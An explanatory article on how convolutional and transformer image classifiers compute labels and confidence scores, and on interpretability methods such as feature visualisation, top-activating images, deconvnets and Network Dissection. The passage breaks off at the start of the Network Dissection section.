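# What image classifiers learn in each layer, and why a high confidence score does not show what they rely on

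## How does an image classifier turn pixels into a label and a confidence score?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "Siberian husky" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants, called weights, used in that arithmetic. The network computes a score for every label on the list and outputs the label with the highest score. That score, often something like 98%, is its confidence. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight, but it is much harder to tell what the weights represent in terms of fur, wheels or grass, and researchers have had to find this out by experiment.

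Most of that research uses convolutional networks, which took over the field in 2012, when one of them won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. The winner's five best guesses missed the right label on about 16% of the test photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. GoogLeNet (later renamed InceptionV1), the Google network that won in 2014, is a convenient example because *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the size of every layer. The network is old and small by present standards, but researchers have studied a great many of its individual parts.

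### From pixels to channels

A computer represents a photograph of a husky as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually range from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, builds such grids by hand in *Introduction to Computer Vision*). GoogLeNet takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so it receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers.

The first operation is a convolution, which uses a small grid of weights called a filter. The classifier places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value under it by the matching weight, and records the sum of the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole picture.

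A filter can detect edges. Suppose we make a 3 × 3 filter by hand for a grey picture, with −1 all down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a patch of even sky, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with a dark left column (value 10) and a bright right column (value 200), the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. Over the mirror image of that edge, the sum is −570, so the sign shows which side is brighter.

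After the convolution, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The −570 becomes 0, the same as for blank sky. Without a step like this, the network would be nearly useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a hundred layers of convolution alone could do no more than one layer.

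The grid of numbers that one filter produces is called a channel. It shows where in the picture the filter's pattern appears and how strongly. A unit is either a single neuron (one filter at one position) or a whole channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A feature is a property of images, such as a dark-to-bright edge, that some part of the network responds to.

GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 filters. Each covers a window of 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours, or 147 numbers, and moves two pixels per step. The layer therefore turns the husky image into 64 channels of 112 × 112 activations. The filters' weights were learned during training rather than chosen by hand.

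Pooling then shrinks each channel. GoogLeNet slides a 3 × 3 window over the channel in steps of two and keeps only the largest activation in each window, which reduces the grid to 56 × 56. After pooling, the activations still show that there is an edge in an area, but they show its position less precisely.

The second and later layers repeat these operations, but their filters slide over channels instead of colours, and each filter takes in many channels at once. Quinton and Chin explain in their lecture slides, *CPEN400D Part12 convolutional neural networks*, that each channel maps one lower-level feature, so a filter has to cover several channels to respond to a combination. For example, a filter with large weights on a "vertical edge" channel and a "horizontal edge" channel can respond to a corner. In GoogLeNet's next 3 × 3 layer, each filter combines 576 numbers from a 3 × 3 window across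 64 channels. Higher up, the network consists of nine "Inception modules", which run 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side and stack the resulting channels.

Units in later layers depend on larger regions of the photograph. A unit's region is called its receptive field, and changing a pixel outside it doesn't affect the unit's activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) give a formula for the field's width in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds one less than its window's width, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it.

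GoogLeNet's first convolution has a window 7 pixels wide, so its units have a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Its step of two puts neighbouring activations two pixels apart in the photograph, so the 3-wide pooling window that follows adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. Pooling doubles this spacing to four pixels, so the next 3-wide convolution adds 2 × 4 = 8 and the pooling after it another 8, for a total of 27. The last column below gives the results of continuing this calculation with the widest filter in each module.

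| Stage of GoogLeNet | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| Second pooling | 28 × 28 | 192 | 27 |
| Module 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| Module 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| Module 5b (last) | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

About halfway up the network, the receptive field is already wider than the photograph. These widths somewhat overstate how much of the image influences a unit, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more routes by which to affect the unit than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has much influence. Still, the design does not confine the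 upper layers to the dog, so the snow behind it and the harness on its back can also affect the result.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which drop most of this machinery. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 photograph gives 196 patches. A learned linear map converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The next layers use attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them. An extra vector, which belongs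 to no patch, collects information through these layers, and the final layer computes the class scores from it. Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn most of this from data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs without strong regularization (measures against memorising the training set), the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With training sets of 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed the convolutional networks.

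### From activations to a score

Both designs end in the same way. In GoogLeNet, the last module outputs 1,024 channels of 7 × 7 activations, and the network averages each channel over its 49 positions. This reduces the husky image to 1,024 numbers, each measuring how strongly some feature was present overall, but not where it was.

From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the step out. In slightly different letters, the logit of class k is

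zₖ = wₖ₁a₁ + wₖ₂a₂ + … + wₖₙaₙ + bₖ

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the last hidden layer (n is 1,024 here), wₖ₁ to wₖₙ are the weights that class k gives them, and bₖ is a constant called the bias. With 1,000 classes that makes about a million weights. If a unit has activation 3 and its weight for "Siberian husky" is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the husky logit. If its weight for "tabby cat" is −0.2, it takes 0.6 off the cat logit.

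This is an exact account of the logit, so sorting the 1,024 contributions by size shows which units raised the logit for "Siberian husky" and by how much. But the units are identified only by number, and knowing that unit 417 contributed 1.5 explains little until someone finds out what unit 417 responds to. The network's differentiability helps with this. Stanford's course notes, CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole chain as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel would raise or lower any activation or logit.

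Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … over all classes)

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose a toy classifier knows three classes and the photograph produces these logits:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
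| Siberian husky | 6 | 403.4 | 97.8% |
| Eskimo dog | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Tabby cat | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4% |

The three exponentials add up to 412.5, and 403.4 divided by 412.5 is 0.978. The classifier reports "Siberian husky" with a confidence of about 98%.

The scores depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change the scores, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(100), which cancels. The husky's logit is 4 higher than the Eskimo dog's, so its score is exp(4), or about 55, times as large.

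The score also depends on which other classes the classifier can choose from. If the toy classifier had 997 more classes, each with a logit of 0, each would add exp(0) = 1 to the bottom of the fraction. The husky's logit would still be 6 and the next-highest would still be 2, but the husky's confidence would fall to about 29%. A softmax score is one class's share of the total across all classes. The formula alone does not guarantee that predictions made with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and researchers have to measure it.

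### What training settles, and what it leaves open

Before training, the weights are random, and so are the labels the network assigns. The training program gives the network a photograph whose label is known, computes the softmax scores, and measures the error as a number called the loss. The course notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) define the standard loss as minus the logarithm of the correct class's score. If the toy photograph really shows a husky, the loss is −log(0.978), about 0.02. If it shows an Eskimo dog, the loss is −log(0.018), about 4. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight, in every layer, would raise or lower the loss, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps through the whole collection of photographs many times.

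ImageNet is one of the two image collections that matter most for research on confidence and on what classifiers respond to. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark used in the yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Its classification task has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a network during development) and 100,000 for testing. Each photograph has exactly one label. Some classes, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are so similar that most people would struggle to tell them apart. The full ImageNet collection has some 14 million images, but "ImageNet" alone usually means the version with 1,000 classes.

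GoogLeNet's winning entry left the correct label out of its five highest-scoring labels for 6.67% of the test photographs. To get that result, Szegedy and colleagues averaged the scores of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture. A single network using one crop per picture had a top-five error rate of about 10% on the validation set.

CIFAR-10 is a smaller alternative to ImageNet. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is only 3,072 numbers, so researchers can train many networks on CIFAR-10 in the time it would take to train one on ImageNet.

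In both collections, the training program receives only a picture and a label for each example, with no outline of the dog and no indication that its ears are relevant and the snow is not. The loss depends only on the score of the correct class, so two networks that give the same scores have the same loss, even if one responds to the dog's face and the other to its harness. If huskies in the training photographs often wear harnesses, a positive weight from a harness-detecting unit to the husky logit lowers the loss, and training will tend to produce such a weight.

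The object itself is often the best evidence for a label, and classifiers then learn to use it without being given its location. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) trained a version of GoogLeNet on ImageNet labels alone, then traced the class scores back through the final weights to positions in the picture and drew boxes around the strongest regions. Allowed five guesses, the method got both the label and the box right on about 63% of test images, close to the 66% of an older network whose training had included boxes. This is good evidence that the object usually contributes to the score, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. Neuhaus and colleagues describe classifiers that label a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it.

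When a classifier returns "Siberian husky, 98%", somebody who knows dogs can check the label, and the score can be read from the output. The prediction relies on a feature of the picture if removing or changing that feature would change the prediction or its score. A correct label doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the dog or the harness, because both were in the photograph. The 98% doesn't show this either, because the score is computed from logits, and a logit of 6 has the same effect on the score whichever units contributed to it.

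## How do you make a picture of what a unit responds to?

One way to find out what unit 417 responds to is to build a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. Researchers call this feature visualisation, or activation maximisation. The program keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture, the reverse of what it does in training.

The program starts from random noise. It passes the noise through the network, reads off the unit's activation, and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient, which lists how much a tiny increase in each pixel value would raise or lower that activation. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the picture, then repeats the calculation on the new picture, for hundreds or thousands of steps. If x is the picture, a(x) the activation and ε the step size, each step is

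x → x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural photographs 12 pixels wide. After each step they rescaled the picture to the average overall intensity of the training examples, so that the program could not raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a third-layer unit could easily have had many unrelated peaks. They also fed each unit's picture to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

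### An example with two pixels

Take a picture with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit whose activation is 3x₁ + x₂. If the pixel values had no limit, the best picture would be infinitely bright, so we subtract a penalty for large values and maximise

3x₁ + x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²)

The gradient is (3 − x₁, 1 − x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the program moves to (1.5, 0.5), then to (2.25, 0.75), and halves the remaining distance to (3, 1) at every step. At (3, 1) the gradient is zero and the search ends. The pixel values are in the same proportion as the unit's weights, so this picture is a good record of what the unit responds to.

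To make the picture smoother, we can also subtract ½(x₁ − x₂)². The gradient becomes (3 − 2x₁ + x₂, 1 + x₁ − 2x₂), which is zero at (7/3, 5/3). The difference between the pixels has shrunk from 2 to 2/3, and the activation has dropped from 10 to about 8.7. The unit hasn't changed, so the smoothing rule alone accounts for the new picture. A much heavier smoothing penalty would push the result towards (2, 2). It would do the same for a unit with activation x₁ + 3x₂, making the two units' pictures nearly identical.

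This kind of rule is called a regulariser. Making readable pictures from real networks requires one, for reasons given below. The history of feature visualisation is largely a search for regularisers that make the pictures readable without determining too much of their content.

### What to maximise

The same search works for any quantity the network computes. In the table, a(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of a layer, and zₖ is the logit of class k.

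| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | a(i, j, c) |
| A channel | sum of a(i, j, c) over all positions |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | sum of a(i, j, c)² over all positions and channels |
| A class logit | zₖ |
| A class probability | exp(zₖ) / sum of exp(z) over all classes |

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the channel objective for most of its pictures of GoogLeNet. A network can have millions of neurons but far fewer channels. Still, *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, points out that GoogLeNet has more than 5,000 channels in its convolutional layers, which is too many to look through. Researchers can also maximise a weighted sum of several units, called a direction, or minimise an activation. Before the ReLU removes negative values, one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet responds most positively to wheels and most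 negatively to something that seems to have eyes.

The layer objective became famous through DeepDream, a program that Google released in July 2015. Users usually start from a photograph instead of noise. Because the objective squares each activation, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, activations that are already large have the most influence on the next step. If a patch of cloud slightly activates some dog-face units, each step makes the patch look more like a dog's face, until dog faces fill the sky. The resulting picture shows what the layer as a whole, rather than a single unit, responds to in that photograph.

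To picture a class, a program can maximise either its logit or its softmax probability, and the logit usually gives better pictures. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the method to networks trained on ImageNet in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They maximised the logit minus a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values. When they tried maximising the probability, the class was hard to see in the results. They argued that a program can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of the other classes. Only the differences between logits affect the probability, so the toy classifier from the last section would still give "Siberian husky" 97.8% with a husky logit of 2 instead of 6, as long as the other two logits were also 4 lower. A picture can therefore get a high husky probability by containing nothing that resembles an Eskimo dog or a cat.

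That explanation may be incomplete. Olah and colleagues suggest that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. This has some mathematical support, because the gradient of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is very small for a class that starts at one in a thousand. But a standard rewriting of the softmax that makes the search easier did not improve their pictures.

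Maximising a class's probability instead of its logit also has an advantage. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that maximising the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. The picture then shows what the classes share and may miss what distinguishes the hartebeest. Maximising the probability avoids this, and it works if the regulariser is strong enough. Most work still uses logits, including *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to classifiers of tissue samples.

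### Why the plain search produces noise

On an ordinary ImageNet network, the search without a regulariser raises the activation but produces a picture of fine speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show one made for "bell pepper" that the network labels a bell pepper but that looks like noise to a person.

The speckle is high-frequency, meaning that values change sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly alike. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands where the speckle comes from, but they trace an important part of it to pooling and to convolutions that move more than one pixel per step. GoogLeNet's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels along a row alternate between falling inside four windows and falling inside three. Counting both directions, a pixel away from the border falls inside 16, 12 or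 9 windows, depending on its row and column, and this unevenness creates a grid pattern in the gradient. Max pooling makes the speckle worse because it passes the gradient back only to the largest activation in each window.

The number of pixels matters too. Suppose a logit were a weighted sum of GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs, with every weight either +0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing each input by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that raises the logit, would increase it by 15. Choosing each direction at random would typically change the logit by about 0.04. Both changes would be invisible, but the first would overturn almost any prediction. Real networks are more complex, but they can behave much like a weighted sum over small changes.

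An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight alteration. A program can make an adversarial example with the same search used in feature visualisation, except that it starts from a photograph, aims at a wrong class, and keeps the change under a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8 levels out of 255 in any pixel value. Speckled pictures and adversarial examples both arise because the gradient of an ordinary network points mostly towards changes that mean nothing to a person.

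Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ran the search from random noise to collect images that an ordinary network assigned to the class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 by the same kinds of measurement. The set of images that the network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, so a short search from almost any starting image ends inside it, and hardly anything in it looks like a cat.

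If meaningless changes are the trouble, one could train the network to ignore them. Adversarial training does this by replacing the usual loss with a worst case:

minimise, over the weights, the average over photographs x of [ the largest loss(x + δ, label) over all small alterations δ ]

In adversarial training, the program searches for the small alteration to each photograph that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained the same 50-layer network with and without this procedure and visualised units in its last hidden layer without a regulariser. The ordinary network's pictures often looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The adversarially trained network's pictures showed easily recognisable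 features, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting images.

The improvement makes sense because ordinary training rewards correct scores but barely constrains the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. In adversarial training, sensitivity to speckle raises the loss, so training reduces that sensitivity, and the remaining gradient points more towards changes that a person would notice too.

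However, this does not help us read an existing classifier, because the pictures describe a different network, usually a slightly less accurate one. It also does not bring the network fully into line with human vision. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that even the most resistant were far from the 10 to 20 directions of real photographs. They saw signs of recognisable images only for the classes whose sets had the fewest directions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) adds that a network can resist small alterations and still draw the boundaries between its categories where people would not.

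### Regularisers and what they cost

For an ordinary network, the simplest remedy is to penalise speckle directly. The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = sum over i, j of |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

The program then maximises the activation minus some multiple of TV. This is similar to the smoothing rule in the two-pixel example and is still used, for example in *Hypersolid* (2026), to reconstruct images from a network's internal activations. Blurring the picture slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods weaken the object's edges along with the speckle, because edges and speckle are both sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter preserves edges somewhat better because it blurs less across strong edges than within regions.

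Another way to reduce the speckle is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each step, which in effect maximises the average activation over all these versions. Speckle depends on how pixels line up with the network's windows, so it no longer activates the unit when the picture moves by a pixel or turns by a degree, while a dog's face mostly still does. Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

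Random transformations lower the activation that the search reaches. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) ran a recipe of this kind on a vision transformer. The target logit, which the search was supposed to maximise, reached 12.4 without the transformations but only 3.2 with them, although the pictures made with them were closer to real photographs.

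Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust the picture's waves instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate every pixel, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Broad waves dominate in photographs, so the program scales its adjustments to let broad waves change easily and fine waves change slowly. Red, green and blue values also rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and had the program adjust uncorrelated mixtures of the three.

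In the two-pixel example, the average of the pixels is the broad wave and the difference between them is the fine one. If we make the difference change ten times more slowly, the first step from (0, 0) goes to (1.05, 0.95) instead of (1.5, 0.5). The search still ends at (3, 1), because this example has only one peak. A real network's activation has very many peaks, and a program that settles the broad shapes first will probably end on a different peak than it otherwise would. Olah and colleagues could not say whether their method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser by changing which peak it reaches.

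*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses their recipe. It optimises the image in the Fourier basis for 2,048 steps and adds a penalty to encourage dark backgrounds. A reader who doesn't know about the penalty could mistake the darkness for a finding about the network.

The most realistic pictures come from a learned image generator. In the method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2016, a separate network G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code h, into a picture. They trained G on ImageNet to make its pictures look like photographs. The program then adjusts the code rather than the pixels, searching for the h that maximises a(G(h)) minus a small penalty on h. A change to the code alters the whole picture coherently, so the results have natural colours and a sensible overall layout. Methods that adjust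 each pixel separately tend to produce a picture for "bell pepper" with pieces of pepper scattered all over it. The scattering might mean that the network responds only to pieces of pepper, or it might be a by-product of adjusting pixels separately. A generator produces a whole pepper, but there is no easy way to find out whether the wholeness comes from the generator or the classifier.

All of these methods tend to give one picture per unit, even when the unit responds to several kinds of thing. To get a variety, Olah and colleagues make several pictures at once and reward them for being different. For each picture they compute a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

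Gᵢⱼ = sum over positions (x, y) of aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

They write the entries of picture p's matrix out as one long list, vec(Gₚ), and add to the objective

C = − sum over all pairs p ≠ q of [ vec(Gₚ) · vec(G_q) ] / [ ‖vec(Gₚ)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖ ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, and it equals 1 when their entries are in the same proportions. If fur and eyes appear in the same places within one picture and another picture has only fur, their matrices differ and C goes up.

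One unit in GoogLeNet shows why the diversity term is useful. Without the term, the unit's picture has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. With it, some of the pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves. All of them have fur, which suggests that the unit responds to fur, and photographs that activate it broadly confirm this. But the term rewards any difference between pictures, and Olah and colleagues found that it can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the pictures should be, or how to measure the difference.

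### MACO and the methods since

By 2017 this toolkit gave good pictures of GoogLeNet, but it worked badly on the larger networks that followed. Fel and colleagues found out why. They used the Fourier recipe to make a picture for every ImageNet logit of a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each wave across the pictures. The pictures had far more of the fine waves than photographs do. The recipe slows the growth of fine waves, but in deep networks this was not enough to keep them out.

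Their solution, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), doesn't let the program change the strength of the waves at all. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

maximise, over φ, the average over random transformations τ of a( τ( F⁻¹( r · exp(iφ) ) ) )

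Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and i is the square root of −1. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, which the program can still change. It cannot build up speckle, because the strength of the fine waves is fixed. Two transformations, random crops and a little added noise, are enough.

To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues tested pictures made for one network on six others. When the pictures were made for ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the other networks recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of those made with MACO and 20% to 64% of those made with the Fourier recipe. Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO's pictures did better than people who had seen the Fourier ones. The Fourier group did not do significantly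 better than people who had seen no pictures.

The constraint has drawbacks. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the things a network responds to, including spurious features, may appear only in pictures whose spectrum differs from that of natural photographs. MACO cannot produce such pictures. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a unit responds to in it, found that MACO gave slightly noisier, paler results when used this way.

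*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for a picture whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises the activation. The photographs are either of the target class or ones that activate the target unit strongly. Suppose a "dog's eye" channel has activations of 5, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a typical photograph, while a picture covered in eyes has 5, 5, 5 and 4. VITAL sorts both lists, compares them rank by rank and penalises the squared differences, here 0, 16, 25 and 16, so the surplus eyes disappear. Photographs of beaks often contain grass too, so when the target is a unit inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to that unit.

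Görgün and colleagues tested pictures made for a ResNet-50 on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP picked the right class for 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of MACO's pictures to the class they were made for, which is hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues report for other networks classifying MACO's pictures. The networks and settings differ, and each group had invented the method that won its comparison, so the exact margins deserve little weight. The methods also differ in what they show, with MACO's picture closer to what the unit responds to most and VITAL's closer to what the relevant photographs have in common as the network processes them.

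The newest method, EnergyDPS, replaces hand-made regularisers with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method, shows that maximising an activation s(x) minus a penalty λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty is in effect an assumption about which pictures are likely, and the smoothing rule assumes that neighbouring pixels are probably alike. Because the single most probable picture can be very unlike a typical one, EnergyDPS instead draws samples from p(x) · exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how likely x is as a natural image and β sets how much weight the activation gets. At each diffusion step, the program nudges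 the image in the direction that raises s.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 SAE features of DINOv3, a large vision network. An SAE feature is a direction that a small added network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out from a layer's activations. They tuned both methods to reach similar activations, and four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory, and Zhou and colleagues concede that favoring natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

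*LINE* (2026) doesn't use gradients. It searches for a description in words that fits the unit, has an image generator draw it, and measures the unit's activation. This avoids the speckle, and it requires access only to the unit's activation, not to the weights. However, the activations are often lower than those from a gradient-based method, and the result depends on where the search starts. It starts from the names of the ImageNet classes, and for a unit that responds to graduation dress, none of those names was close enough for the search to find the right description.

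## How can real photographs show what a unit detects?

Real photographs avoid a problem with optimised pictures, which mix what the unit responds to with what the regulariser allows. A program can run the network on every photograph in a collection, record unit 417's activation for each and sort the photographs by activation. Those with the highest activations are the unit's top-activating images. If the unit is a channel, the program can take its largest activation in each photograph and crop the photograph to the receptive field of the position where that activation occurs.

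A photograph shows many things at once, so it can be hard to tell which of them a unit detects. *Learned Features* describes a hypothetical channel whose top-activating images show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel might respond to the dog, the ball or both. *Feature Visualization* puts photographs next to optimised pictures for several GoogLeNet units. One pair is captioned "Baseball—or stripes?" because the photographs suggest baseballs and the optimised picture suggests stripes. Another is captioned "Clouds—or fluffiness?" An optimised picture only has to raise the unit's activation, so it can leave out anything that merely appears alongside the cause in photographs.

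### Looking below the top of the list

Photographs show what activates a unit weakly or not at all, whereas an optimised picture shows only an extreme.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the images that activate a unit most can be a poor guide to how it responds to other images of the same object. They studied AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, using about 720,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 top-activating images were monarch butterflies. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared an object, so this unit qualifies. But the collection had 1,241 photographs of monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

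Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, and more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. That figure is high partly because only about one photograph in 580 was a monarch. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and just 5% of the other photographs, about 97% of the photographs it responded to would not be monarchs. It is harder to explain why the unit's activation was zero for 72 monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

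Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, found a milder version of this. They took units that seemed easy to name and sampled photographs from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's list. The names fitted the top 0.1% well, but further down the photographs often showed quite different things, though names of colours still fitted better than other names. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs, so even a perfect detector for one class would soon run out of examples.

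### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to show which part of a photograph had caused an activation. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the classifier's operations in reverse:

1. Run the photograph through the classifier. In every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
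2. In the layer of interest, set every activation to zero except the one under study.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where its switch points and filling the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Apply the ReLU.
5. Convolve the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This gives an estimate of the activity in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

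Suppose a pooling window held 2, 9, 1 and 4. The classifier kept only the 9. On the way back down, the deconvnet puts the value it is carrying in the second position and zeros in the other three, so the reversal is only approximate. The final image looks like a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine pieces of photograph seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background, which a viewer looking at the foreground objects would have missed. Projections from AlexNet's second layer also revealed artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's step of four pixels. Reducing the step to two pixels and using smaller filters made the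 network more accurate.

The deconvnet is now mainly of historical interest. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that it does not always work well in networks without max pooling, which have no switches. In the network tested there, it gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. The switches come from the photograph, so some of the detail in the earlier projections may reflect the photograph's layout rather than the unit.

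### Network Dissection

Somebody still has to look at the pictures for thousands of units and decide what each unit's pictures have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated that step in *Network Dissection*. They combined several existing image collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, people had outlined the relevant pixels by hand, which gives a mask marking where the concept appears in each photograph.

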